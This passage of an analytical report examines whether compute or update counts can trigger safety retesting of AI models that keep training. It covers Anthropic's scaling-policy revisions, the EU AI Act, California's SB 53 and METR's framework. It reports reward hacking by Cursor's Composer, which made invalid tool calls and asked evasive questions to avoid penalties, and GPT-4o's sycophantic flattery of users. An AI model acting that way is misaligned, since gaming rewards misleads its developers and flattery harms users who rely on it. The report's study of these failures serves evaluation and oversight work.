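Release announcements seldom show whether a model's weights changed. LatestLY's report on xAI's Grok 4.20 Beta 2 lists better instruction-following, fewer hallucinations, cleaner typesetting of formulas and more precise triggering of image search. Some of these improvements could come from new weights and some from new software around the model.

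Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the weights of these models normally stay fixed between releases. It also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought continual learning might be less difficult than it seemed, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* suggests that developers might not bother with continual learning, because a model can learn a job without changes to its weights if it can hold six months of work in its input.

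In October 2026, Google published research on a method for moving what a model learns in use into its weights, but no large developer appears to have announced a general-purpose model that trains continually on its users. For now, evidence about such training comes mostly from coding tools.

### What the checks before an update look for

Jain describes no test between an update to Tab and its release. Cursor did test Composer, including on CursorBench, its own set of coding tasks, and released a version only if it showed no significant regressions. Such tests are designed to detect a model getting worse, so an update that made Composer much better at breaking into computer systems would have passed them.

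Two of the problems Jackson and colleagues describe involved reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developer did not intend. Composer calls tools, such as a command that reads a file. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call, and the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Later the model began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it was not penalized for code it had not written. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply, but Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

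A counter would have gone up at the same pace before, during and after both episodes. The second episode showed up in an easily computed measure of behaviour, the share of replies that contained an edit, tracked over many versions.

To create practice tasks for Composer 2.5, Cursor deleted a feature from a program and had the model rebuild it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered a deleted function signature from it. In another case, it decompiled Java bytecode (turned compiled code back into something readable) to reconstruct an outside company's interface. Security researchers and attackers use the same skills, so a safety test might look for them. Cursor found these cases with automated monitoring during training. They don't show that the training created the skills, since the base model may already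 have known how to decompile code and only started doing so when it was rewarded.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of a routine update happened at OpenAI. The company released GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a version that was noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

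*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the earlier and shorter of OpenAI's two accounts, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes the training in more detail. For a typical update, OpenAI fine-tunes a base model on good answers and then applies reinforcement learning with a mixture of rewards, including for correctness, safety and users' preferences. It tests many small changes separately and combines the promising ones.

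The April update combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings probably increased sycophancy further because people sometimes favour an agreeable answer.

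OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision.

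The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI has not published the number of steps, tokens or FLOP in the update, but those counts alone would not have shown the effect of the thumbs-up reward. Adding a reward changes how training scores the model's attempts, not necessarily how many attempts there are. Runs of the same length with and without the reward would have the same counts, even though, on OpenAI's account, the run with it would produce a more sycophantic model.

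It is also unclear where the count of training steps should start. OpenAI says that every major update involves new post-training, which it describes as starting from a base model. If each update repeats the whole process, the April version was trained from a base model rather than from the previous version. Suppose the earlier version took 10,000 steps from the base and the April one took 10,500 with different rewards. The difference of 500 would be a poor measure of how much the model changed, because the two runs share only their starting point. A developer could cautiously count all 10,500 steps as training since the last test, but a limit meant for small increments would then trigger a retest at every update.

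Setting off a retesting trigger would have made no difference here, since OpenAI tested this version anyway. A trigger determines when a developer tests, but this failure came from gaps in what the tests covered.

The update changed GPT-4o's behaviour, but nothing in either account suggests that it made the model better at anything dangerous. A retest of its ability to help with weapons would probably have given the same result as before. A dangerous capability would also not come to light in the way this problem did. Any user can notice flattery, but only a few people would notice that a model had become better at virology, and some of them would have reason to keep it secret.

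OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. It later concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch", which complicates any trigger that sorts updates by size. The company also committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good.

### Gains between releases and the compute behind them

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search. Every earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times the compute of the one before.

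Epoch AI's explanation is that training after the base run became much more productive. Until about September 2024, most developers spent roughly 100 times as much compute on the base run as on all later training. New methods for training models to reason then let developers cut base-run compute about tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who had needed $200 million of base training and $2 million of later training could get the same result with $20 million and $2 million, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. A FLOP limit calibrated on the older models would have been far too loose for the newer ones, and no one could have detected this from the FLOP count.

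Epoch AI estimates that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times its training compute, even though the largest training runs were growing fivefold a year. A rule requiring new tests at four times GPT-4's training compute would have missed most frontier models. More compute also did not reliably make models more capable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

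These figures are estimates from outside the companies, and Epoch AI describes the tenfold saving as a rough number that varies by benchmark. Its figures also leave out experiments, and these probably made GPT-5 more expensive to develop overall than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI adds that a model's total compute is hard to define, because if a large model writes the training data for a smaller one, the smaller one's total might reasonably include the compute that trained the large one.

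Total training compute may also start to track ability again. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for the new kind of training could grow tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of the base run's compute, it would equal the base run after eight months, and further growth would then noticeably raise the total. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5 for this reason.

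GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 came from different training runs, so they are an imperfect guide to a single model that keeps training. Cursor's Composer models are a closer match because Composer 2, released in March 2026, and Composer 2.5 both start from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor credits Composer 2.5's improvement to more training, harder tasks and new methods, including 25 times as many synthetic tasks. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranks third on an independent index of coding agents.

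Cursor added a large amount of training to the same base model, and the model's ability reportedly improved, as supporters of counters would predict. But the kind of training changed along with the amount. As the model began to solve most of its practice problems, Cursor selected and wrote harder ones, so the model probably learned more per token late in the run than early on. Cursor also started to insert short hints at the point where the model had gone wrong and trained it to act as though it had seen them, which gives the model more precise information from the same attempt. Outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from the amount of training.

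Cursor's post also reports that applying one adjustment to a model with a trillion weights takes 0.2 seconds, but it doesn't give the number of adjustments.

### The missing public record

Outsiders can at least test one version against another. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reported large changes over the three months, including worse results from GPT-4 on identifying prime numbers and writing code that ran. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but it had not lost ability. The newer version wrapped its code in formatting marks, which the test counted as broken code. On the prime numbers, both versions seemed mostly to be guessing, but their usual guesses differed. The study still showed that a service can change considerably while keeping the same name.

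Even a flawless comparison of model versions gives only a score for each version. A test of compute or update counters also needs the amount of training between versions. For compute, researchers rely on estimates and journalism. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, for example, uses media reports to conclude that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

The closest thing to the missing record is a chart by Jackson and colleagues of Composer's training score over successive versions. A version number is a kind of count. But training is designed to raise that score, and the broken tool calls show that a model can keep its score from falling without becoming more capable. In the reinforcement learning experiments on a single maths problem, success on the training problem also levelled off long before test scores did.

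Published releases are also a biased sample of updates. Cursor holds back versions that do badly on its tests, and OpenAI drops candidate changes that look unpromising. A version with an alarming jump in abilities might never be released, and then only the developer would know that a small amount of training had produced it.

Deployment records cannot settle whether compute or update counts work as triggers for retesting. They show that developers can update a model several times a day and that a routine update can change its behaviour badly. They don't show whether either count tracks capability gains closely or barely at all.

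A fairly modest disclosure would make the test possible. For each version, the developer would report which version it started from, the number of gradient steps and their batch size, the training tokens, and the FLOP. Tokens the model wrote itself would be counted separately from text the developer supplied. The developer would also report each version's score on one fixed capability test, taken with the same prompts and thinking time for every version, and note any change to the rewards or the mix of data. The records would have to include versions the developer discarded.

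A company could publish these counts without revealing its true compute. A researcher testing whether scores rise with FLOP could use an index with the first update set at 100, since dividing every figure by the same number leaves the correlation unchanged. Cursor already publishes such ratios, including the 25-fold increase in synthetic tasks. Setting an actual limit would require absolute figures, which a developer could keep to itself or share in confidence with a regulator.

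Developers of products that update often could learn soonest how often small updates use up the safety margin. Suppose a developer recorded 100 updates, each below some fixed size, and none used up the margin. If the updates were independent and alike, the developer could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of such updates would use it up. On a five-hour cycle, 100 updates take three weeks. With only five updates, the number GPT-4o received in a year, the same calculation could not rule out a rate of 45 per cent. The assumption that updates are alike is the weak part of the calculation, and it would fail as soon as the developer changed the reward, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

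## The triggers in developers' safety policies

Developers have had to write retesting rules without the records that would show whether compute and update counts track capability. Anthropic has published successive versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, so readers can compare its rules over time. The company at first called for retesting after every fourfold increase in compute and every three months. By July 2026 it had dropped the fourfold compute trigger, kept a time interval and added a judgement about whether a new model is much more capable than earlier ones. Between October 2024 and July 2026 its triggers never used a count of gradient steps, training tokens or raw FLOP. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own frameworks, so Anthropic's history cannot be taken to represent the whole industry.

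### Fourfold compute and a clock

Anthropic's policy ties stronger safeguards to capability thresholds. In version 2.0, one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The retesting rule determines when Anthropic must test its models against these thresholds again.

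Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes how the company applied its first testing rule. It tested a frontier model for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, weapons and autonomous action once the model reached four times the compute of the most recently tested one, even if that happened partway through training. It also retested its most capable model every three months "to account for finetuning improvements", because the compute threshold would miss gains made after the base run. This schedule covered only the most capable model, so a smaller model that kept training would not have been retested under it until it became the most capable.

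Version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, split the work into a light evaluation and a full assessment. In the light evaluation, Anthropic checked whether a new or existing model was "notably more capable" than the last model to go through a full assessment. A model met that description if either of two conditions held:

- its performance on automated tests in risky subjects had improved by the equivalent of four times the effective compute or more (the compute clause);
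- six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out ability had accumulated (the calendar clause).

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order a full assessment at any time. If neither clause applied and the officer did not order an assessment, the model needed no further testing. Anthropic kept this wording in version 2.2, which was in effect from May 2025 until the rewrite of February 2026.

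| Version | In force from | What called for a full assessment or a new risk analysis | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, as applied in May 2024 | September 2023 | Four times the compute of the most recently tested model | Three months |
| 2.0 to 2.2 | October 2024 | Four times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model | Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Release of a model "significantly more capable" than any in the latest Risk Report | A Risk Report every three to six months |
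| 3.4 | July 2026 | Release of a model significantly more capable than all those whose main risks Anthropic has publicly analysed | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Comparing each model with the last one to have a full assessment was a good choice, because a series of small gains would add up. The comparison's weakness was that the last fully assessed model could be a different, stronger one. Suppose the company had fully assessed a large model that scored 50 per cent on a dangerous-capability test, and a series of updates then raised a small model's score from 30 to 48 per cent. The small model would need no full assessment, because it would not count as notably more capable than the large one. That is reasonable if the large model was safely below every threshold and the small one has the same profile of strengths. But effective compute averages over subjects, so an update that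 taught the small model a great deal about one subject might hardly change its effective compute.

### Why Anthropic counted months

Anthropic planned to track effective compute during base training, so the compute clause applied mainly to base runs. Most work on a model after release therefore fell under the calendar clause. Anthropic explained that it measured this work in calendar time "since we do not yet have a metric to estimate the impact". In a footnote, it described the search for such a metric as an ongoing area of research.

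The company had exact logs of its own fine-tuning and could have set a limit in steps, tokens or FLOP without extra work, but it set the limit in calendar time. It didn't say that it had considered and rejected those counts, so the choice is weak evidence against them. The choice does show that in 2024 a leading developer did not claim to know how much capability a given amount of fine-tuning adds.

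A calendar trigger can also catch improvements that training counters miss. The calendar clause covered a broad category of these, including better prompting and agent scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks), which change what a model can do without further training. A calendar trigger can also lead to retesting after other people find better ways to train the model, which the developer's counters don't measure.

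But six months between tests is too long to catch a jump like the one in the thousand-example experiment, where a better teacher model appeared within a week. The interval is also the same whether the developer trains constantly or not at all. A developer that releases new weights every five hours, as Cursor said it could with its coding model, would put out about 876 versions between tests.

Anthropic informally estimated that post-training enhancements bring a threefold gain a year, or a factor of about 1.7 over six months. On the baseline curve in the earlier example, that is less than four points, while the compute clause allowed nine. So on average the calendar clause would trigger a full assessment well before the gain reached fourfold. But the estimate is an average over many techniques and many months, and some small updates have brought far larger gains in a single short run. An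 interval set by the average rate offers little protection against such gains.

### From three months to six

Anthropic doubled the interval in October 2024 because the three-month schedule had led its teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. Many of the tests it wanted to run are slow. Anthropic had reported in May 2024 that trials comparing people who use a model with people who use a search engine need good expert baselines, enough participants and careful statistics. Automated tasks in which a model acts on its own need realistic and secure environments, and staff may have to review the model's actions by hand. Question-and-answer tests are quick, but Anthropic thought they reflected real risk less well and proposed using them to decide when to run the slower tests. The light evaluation in Version 2.0 follows much the same idea.

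On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also lists how it fell short of the policy's first version. Its last evaluations before the change finished three days after the three-month limit. The company argued that the delay let its teams draw out the models' abilities better, and that a six-month interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. Some evaluations also left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or letting the model reason step by step. The company judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk.

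A sound argument for the longer interval is that a rushed test can miss a model's abilities and so overstate the safety margin, and repeating the test every three months doesn't correct that. But even with better tests, a six-month interval leaves a model that trains continually without a full assessment for twice as long. A developer could reduce that drawback by running light evaluations throughout. Version 2.0 did commit Anthropic to testing its models routinely, but it set no frequency for the light evaluations.

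### How much room a factor of four leaves

Anthropic didn't explain in version 2.0 why it chose a multiple of four. On the baseline curve from the earlier example, a fourfold increase in compute adds nine points, so a model 25 points below the threshold would still be below it after two such increases. If the baseline instead gained about 42 points per tenfold increase in compute, a single fourfold increase would use up the 25-point margin.

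The first policy also had a safety buffer of 6x in effective compute between current models and a threshold. A model that Anthropic found to be exactly 6x below the threshold, and tested again after a 4x gain, would still be 1.5x below it. That 1.5x margin had to cover whatever the compute clause did not measure, chiefly gains from post-training enhancements. If enhancements add a factor of three a year, they add about 1.3x in three months, which is within the margin, but 1.7x in six months, which exceeds it.

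Anthropic removed the buffer in the same revision that doubled the interval, so the two never conflicted in the text. It explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently what buffer a model needs, though it still considered a buffer worth aiming for. It also acknowledged that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the 6x buffer, and had used observation and rough predictions instead. It thought this posed minimal risk while capability rose fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

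Changes with scale are smooth in base runs, but the experiments on small updates found much sharper ones. A buffer that a developer can justify from base runs may therefore be too small for later updates.

Without the buffer, the policy depended on judgement near a threshold. Anthropic kept a footnote that let the Responsible Scaling Officer restrict further training to less than the default fourfold increase when a model was just below a threshold. That power would be useful in the example, where a model scoring 55 per cent against a threshold of 60 would cross it after about a 2.2-fold increase, long before the fourfold trigger. Under the footnote, the officer "may" set a lower limit, but no particular score made one mandatory.

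The field's rate of growth may be one reason Anthropic paired the fourfold trigger with the six-month one, although the company did not say so. It estimated that training compute for leading models had grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year and that better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8. Together these make effective compute grow nearly twelvefold a year, so it would quadruple in a little under seven months. A developer keeping up with that trend would reach both triggers at about the same time.

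### What the trigger set off

When either clause applied, Anthropic aimed to finish the full assessment and decide what to do within about a month. The company had to argue that it had identified the most likely ways to misuse the model, and then run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It had to test versions without the safety training that makes a model refuse, because refusals can hide ability. At a minimum, it had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. Finally, it informally forecast how much the scores would rise with further training and better elicitation before the next full assessment.

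That forecast is an estimate of g(n), the gain made during untested training. Anthropic conceded that forecasting this gain was an open research question. The forecast had to support the conclusion that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". A surprising advance could therefore invalidate an assessment, but the policy did not make one a trigger in itself. Someone would have to notice the advance and persuade the officer to act before the six months were up.

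The burden of proof partly made up for this. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it and apply the stronger safeguards. An uncertain retest result therefore led to more protection.

The first version of Anthropic's policy required elicitation to use at least 1 per cent of compute. Version 2.0 replaced this with a general duty to match what a realistic attacker might do. If the 1 per cent referred to the base run, it came to 9 × 10^22 FLOP for the earlier example of a model with 10^11 weights. Training that model on a billion tokens a day would take 150 days to use as much. Elicitation on that scale could have covered months of later updates in advance, provided that the testers chose data at least as useful for dangerous skills as the data the model later trained on. Anthropic had already observed that there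 is no clear distinction between trying extremely hard to elicit a dangerous ability and simply training the model to have it.

Anthropic treated customers' fine-tuning differently. For models that customers fine-tune through its products, it committed to filtering the training data for harmful content and running an automated evaluation to check that the model had not become less harmless. It exempted only a few very low-risk cases involving its own staff. The check applied to jobs of any size, so customers could not avoid it by running a small one. It covered behaviour, while the full assessment covered capability by leaving headroom in case someone improved the model through these products or stole it. This division suits the evidence, since a tiny update can weaken refusals and an automated test for that takes little effort to run. However, it relies on the headroom being large enough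 to cover what customers can teach a model, an effect Anthropic called very difficult to estimate.

These versions also used effective compute to limit further training. Anthropic committed that if it had a model that needed stronger security than it could yet provide, it would not train another of comparable or greater capability, defined as 1x or more in effective compute.

### The 2026 rewrite

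Anthropic had begun to move away from fixed multiples two weeks before the rewrite. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. But it added that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" the capabilities of Claude Opus 4.5, without setting a numerical threshold.

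Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and contained no 4x trigger. Anthropic replaced the sequence of light evaluation and full assessment with Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. A Risk Report covers all the company's publicly deployed models, describes the evaluations and safeguards for each, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The company may analyse similar models together.

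Two events required Anthropic to produce an analysis between Risk Reports. The first was the public release of a model that Anthropic determined to be significantly more capable than any in the latest report. The second was a determination that a model it used internally posed significant risks beyond those of its public models, after which it had 30 days to publish the analysis. Any internal model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically met the second condition. Anthropic did not define "significantly more capable" as a score, a multiple or a margin.

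Version 3.3, in May 2026, refined the rule for these extra analyses. By version 3.4, Anthropic was comparing a new model with every model whose risks it had publicly analysed, including in the system cards it publishes with new models, instead of only those in the latest Risk Report. This avoids repeating an analysis, but it makes the depth of the earlier analysis matter a great deal. Suppose a Risk Report covers a model that scores 35 per cent, and a later system card briefly discusses the risks of one that scores 45. A third model that scores 52 is 17 points above the model in the Risk Report but only 7 above the one in the system card, a gap that may not seem significant.

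Version 3.4 also allowed a Risk Report to describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. If a model was updated every five hours, the tested weights could be 144 versions old when the report came out. If one report used the full 30 days and the next, six months later, used none, the dates they covered would be about seven months apart.

Neither version 3.0 nor version 3.4 makes clear whether releasing new weights for a model already in use counts as publicly deploying a model. If it does, a company that updates every five hours would have to judge capability almost five times a day. If only named releases count, a continually trained model could improve for up to seven months without triggering an analysis. Versions 2.0 to 2.2 were clearer because the light evaluation applied to existing models as well as new ones.

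Anthropic kept the idea behind effective compute elsewhere in the policy, in a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. To explain what doubling the rate of progress would mean, Anthropic describes a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling that rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold scaleup. The company has revised this threshold twice since version 3.0 and says it has proven difficult to put into practice, which suggests that effective progress was still hard to measure.

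### How the change appeared in the record

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years. The policy's changelog does not explain what happened to the 4x rule. Its entry for version 3.0 has two sentences, which call the update a comprehensive rewrite and link to an explanation elsewhere. The summary on the company's updates page mentions the new Risk Reports and safety roadmaps but not the 4x rule.

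The old rule still appears in the changelog of Anthropic's version 3.4, in the October 2024 entry explaining the move from three months to six. A reader who found that entry could easily conclude that the rule remained in force. Anthropic gave the 2024 change its own paragraph, with the old interval, the new one and the reason. A company that drops a rule requiring it to test its models should give at least that much notice.

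### What Anthropic gained and lost

The main argument for dropping the multiple is that it measured base training, while gains in ability have come increasingly from later training. A model could learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning and improve greatly on dangerous tasks without changing a measure taken during its base run. Anthropic could have fixed this by computing the multiple from scores after all training, but because of measurement error, a threshold of exactly 4x would have looked more precise than it was.

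A company that simply asks whether a model is significantly more capable can also consider evidence that a single multiple can miss. For example, it could decide that a jump in virology alone was enough.

Some of the thresholds also matter less to a retesting rule than they used to. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic committed to keeping its stronger protections against helping people with basic training make chemical and biological weapons. If those protections are always on, retesting whether a model has reached that threshold changes little. The company was also already finding it hard to show that its models were below the research threshold. A trigger based on a safety margin is useful only while the developer can show that some margin remains. After that, the developer has to show that its safeguards work.

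An argument Anthropic made in 2024 weighs against this. It defended deciding in advance which test results count as dangerous because clear commitments help to prevent production pressures from relaxing standards, even though the thresholds may be "somewhat crude or arbitrary". The reasoning applies equally to the decision to test. In version 3.4, the company that wants to release a model also decides whether the model is significantly more capable, and finding that it is creates more work before or around the release. In a close case, that could push a company acting in good faith to find that the model is not significantly more capable.

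A fixed rule is also easier for outsiders to check. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third-party review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Under the older rule, a reviewer could ask to see the effective-compute estimate for each model and compare it with the threshold of four. Under the newer wording, the reviewer can confirm that someone made a determination but has no stated standard for judging it wrong. Anthropic knew that it was three days late in 2024 because the rule set a deadline. The six-month limit between Risk Reports can still be checked this way, but the policy no longer has a fixed trigger that responds to capability.

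For a model that keeps training after release, losing the 4x rule probably matters less than losing the light evaluation of existing models. The 4x rule was designed around base runs and might seldom have been triggered between them. Under the light evaluation, Anthropic at least had to check a deployed model against the last one it had fully assessed. Versions 3.0 and 3.4 do not require similar routine tests between Risk Reports, although the company may well run them anyway.

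Anthropic could restore much of outsiders' ability to check when retesting is due without going back to a multiple of compute. It could choose a few automated tests for each dangerous subject, publish how large a rise in each score it would treat as significant, and record the scores of every version it releases. Reviewers could then check whether a model was "significantly more capable", and the company could still act on smaller changes that worried it. It would still need to update the tests as models outgrow them, and a published threshold gives a developer a reason to stop just short of it.

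## How laws count training done after release

Anthropic can decide for itself what makes a model "significantly more capable", but a law also has to bind companies that would rather not test at all. Lawmakers have therefore looked for a quantity that outsiders can check, and most have chosen FLOP. They use it mainly to decide which developers and models a law covers. The laws mostly leave it to judgement when a covered model must be retested.

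### Compute decides who is covered

The EU's AI Act (2024) applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". Providers, the companies that put these models on the market, must evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, which enforces these duties, interprets them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

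The Commission also uses a lower compute figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide what counts as a general-purpose model. It calls compute an imperfect proxy for capabilities but favors it because one number reflects both the size of the model and the amount of training data, and providers can estimate it fairly easily.

A provider has to estimate the total compute before the base run starts, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross 10^25 FLOP. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking compute throughout the model's lifecycle. The model in the earlier example had a base run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Further training on a billion tokens a day would take four and a half years to bring it over the threshold, but a single reinforcement learning run using 37.5 per cent as much compute as the base run would raise the total to 1.24 × 10^25.

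The EU AI Act does not make clear whether training after release counts toward a model's total compute. One of its recitals, the explanatory passages that open the act, describes cumulative compute as covering work to enhance a model "prior to deployment". On a literal reading, continual training after release would never add to the total. But the Commission tells providers to monitor compute over the model's whole lifecycle, which makes little sense unless later training counts. Its general rule is also that providers should include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. A provider that relied on the recital would risk a fine from the Commission, which gained the power to issue fines in August 2026.

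The United States had a similar gap. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) points out that the order left unclear whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could have trained a model to just below the threshold and called any further training fine-tuning. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

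California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model with a base run of 9 × 10^25 operations could therefore come under the law months after release if its developer keeps training it.

California had earlier come close to writing effective compute into law. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047 covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well, on common benchmarks, as one trained in 2024 with 10^26 operations. The final bill, as Pistillo and Villalobos recount, replaced this with a plain count of operations and a minimum cost of $100 million. The draft would have kept up with better training methods, but developers would have had to choose benchmarks and forecast their models' performance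 to learn whether the law applied. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and his veto message asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks.

### When a covered model needs another test

The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the base run starts, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final text explicitly applies the compute threshold for creating a new model only to other companies that modify an existing one. A provider could therefore multiply its own model's training compute by ten without legally creating a new model.

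The provider must still assess and reduce systemic risk continuously, so it can't avoid testing by keeping each update small. The Commission suggests combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones "at regular intervals and before key decisions in the lifecycle of the model". The guidelines don't specify an interval or an amount of training, so an outsider would struggle to show that a particular retest came too late. Such questions may be settled in private. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fail.

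One procedure in the guidelines does work like a reassessment trigger. A provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP can argue that it lacks the abilities of the most advanced models, using evidence such as benchmark scores. If the Commission agrees, the model leaves the systemic-risk class, but the provider must notify the Commission again when any fact behind the decision changes substantially. If the Commission had accepted a model because it scored 35 per cent on some test, an update that raised the score to 55 per cent would require a new notification, however few FLOP it used. The provider would therefore have to keep running the test to detect such changes.

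The act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, stresses that operators need to anticipate which changes will bring new duties, such as moving a system from a low-risk use to a high-risk one. Under these rules, a high-risk system that keeps learning needs no new assessment for changes that its provider fixed in advance and documented in the first assessment. That could work for a system with one narrow job. The provider of a general-purpose model, however, would have to predict what the model will learn from millions of users, and the experiments on small updates suggest that nobody can do that well.

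For the most advanced models, much of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice that providers can follow to show they comply with the act. The code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, commits signatories to adopt a state-of-the-art framework for managing risk. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on that chapter and wrote it in the voice of an imaginary developer. METR warns that the draft may not fully comply with the code and does not consider it an ideal policy.

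The imaginary developer runs light, possibly automated evaluations at several points during development:

- at each doubling of effective compute;
- after each phase of post-training;
- before giving the model new tools, opening it to new teams or using it for significant internal operations;
- when the model shows new capabilities on benchmarks.

The developer runs the full process before release and whenever there is a material change in what the model can do, what it tends to do or how people can use it. It also repeats the process at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. The developer can skip a six-month review if nothing relevant has changed since its last report to the AI Office, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed.

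A doubling is half the fourfold increase that Anthropic dropped as a trigger. On the baseline curve used earlier, a doubling corresponds to 4.5 points, so five doublings would fit inside a 25-point margin. But measurement error matters more when the trigger is a smaller increase. With an uncertainty of plus or minus three points, an apparent doubling could be anything from a 1.3-fold to a 3.2-fold increase. METR leaves a blank after the list of trigger points for the developer to justify its choice, but the published evidence would not help much with that justification.

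The trigger that best fits a continually trained model is the end of each phase of post-training. For a coding model that gets new weights every five hours, somebody would have to decide whether each cycle is a phase. One exception lets a developer skip the six-monthly review if the model's capabilities have not changed, but the developer needs some test to know that. Another exempts models that are no longer among the most capable, so an older model drops off the schedule once a stronger one comes out, even if people still use it and the developer still trains it.

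The "similarly safe or safer" exception is better designed. In METR's August 2025 version, the new model must score no higher than a reference model on light capability tests, within a negligible margin of error, and the developer must know of no other change that would materially raise the risk. The reference model must either have gone through a full assessment or have been on sale before 10 July 2025. A model that got only the lighter treatment can't become the next reference, so small gains can't accumulate across comparisons. The exception's weakness is that older models can serve as references without a full assessment under the code.

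California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report, the law's main disclosure, when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially" by an amount of compute. It requires the largest developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, which leaves them much the same discretion as Anthropic's current policy does.

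| Rule | What the compute figure decides | What calls for another look at the model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP, the model presumptively has systemic risk | A continuous duty, with no set amount of training |
| EU guidelines on modifiers | Above a third of the original compute, the modifier takes on a provider's duties | Crossing that line |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations, the law covers the model | Release of a new or substantially modified model |
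| METR's specimen framework | Each doubling of effective compute prompts a light evaluation | Any material change, and six months for the most capable models |

Only METR's specimen uses compute to date a test, and it uses effective compute instead of FLOP.

### The one-third rule

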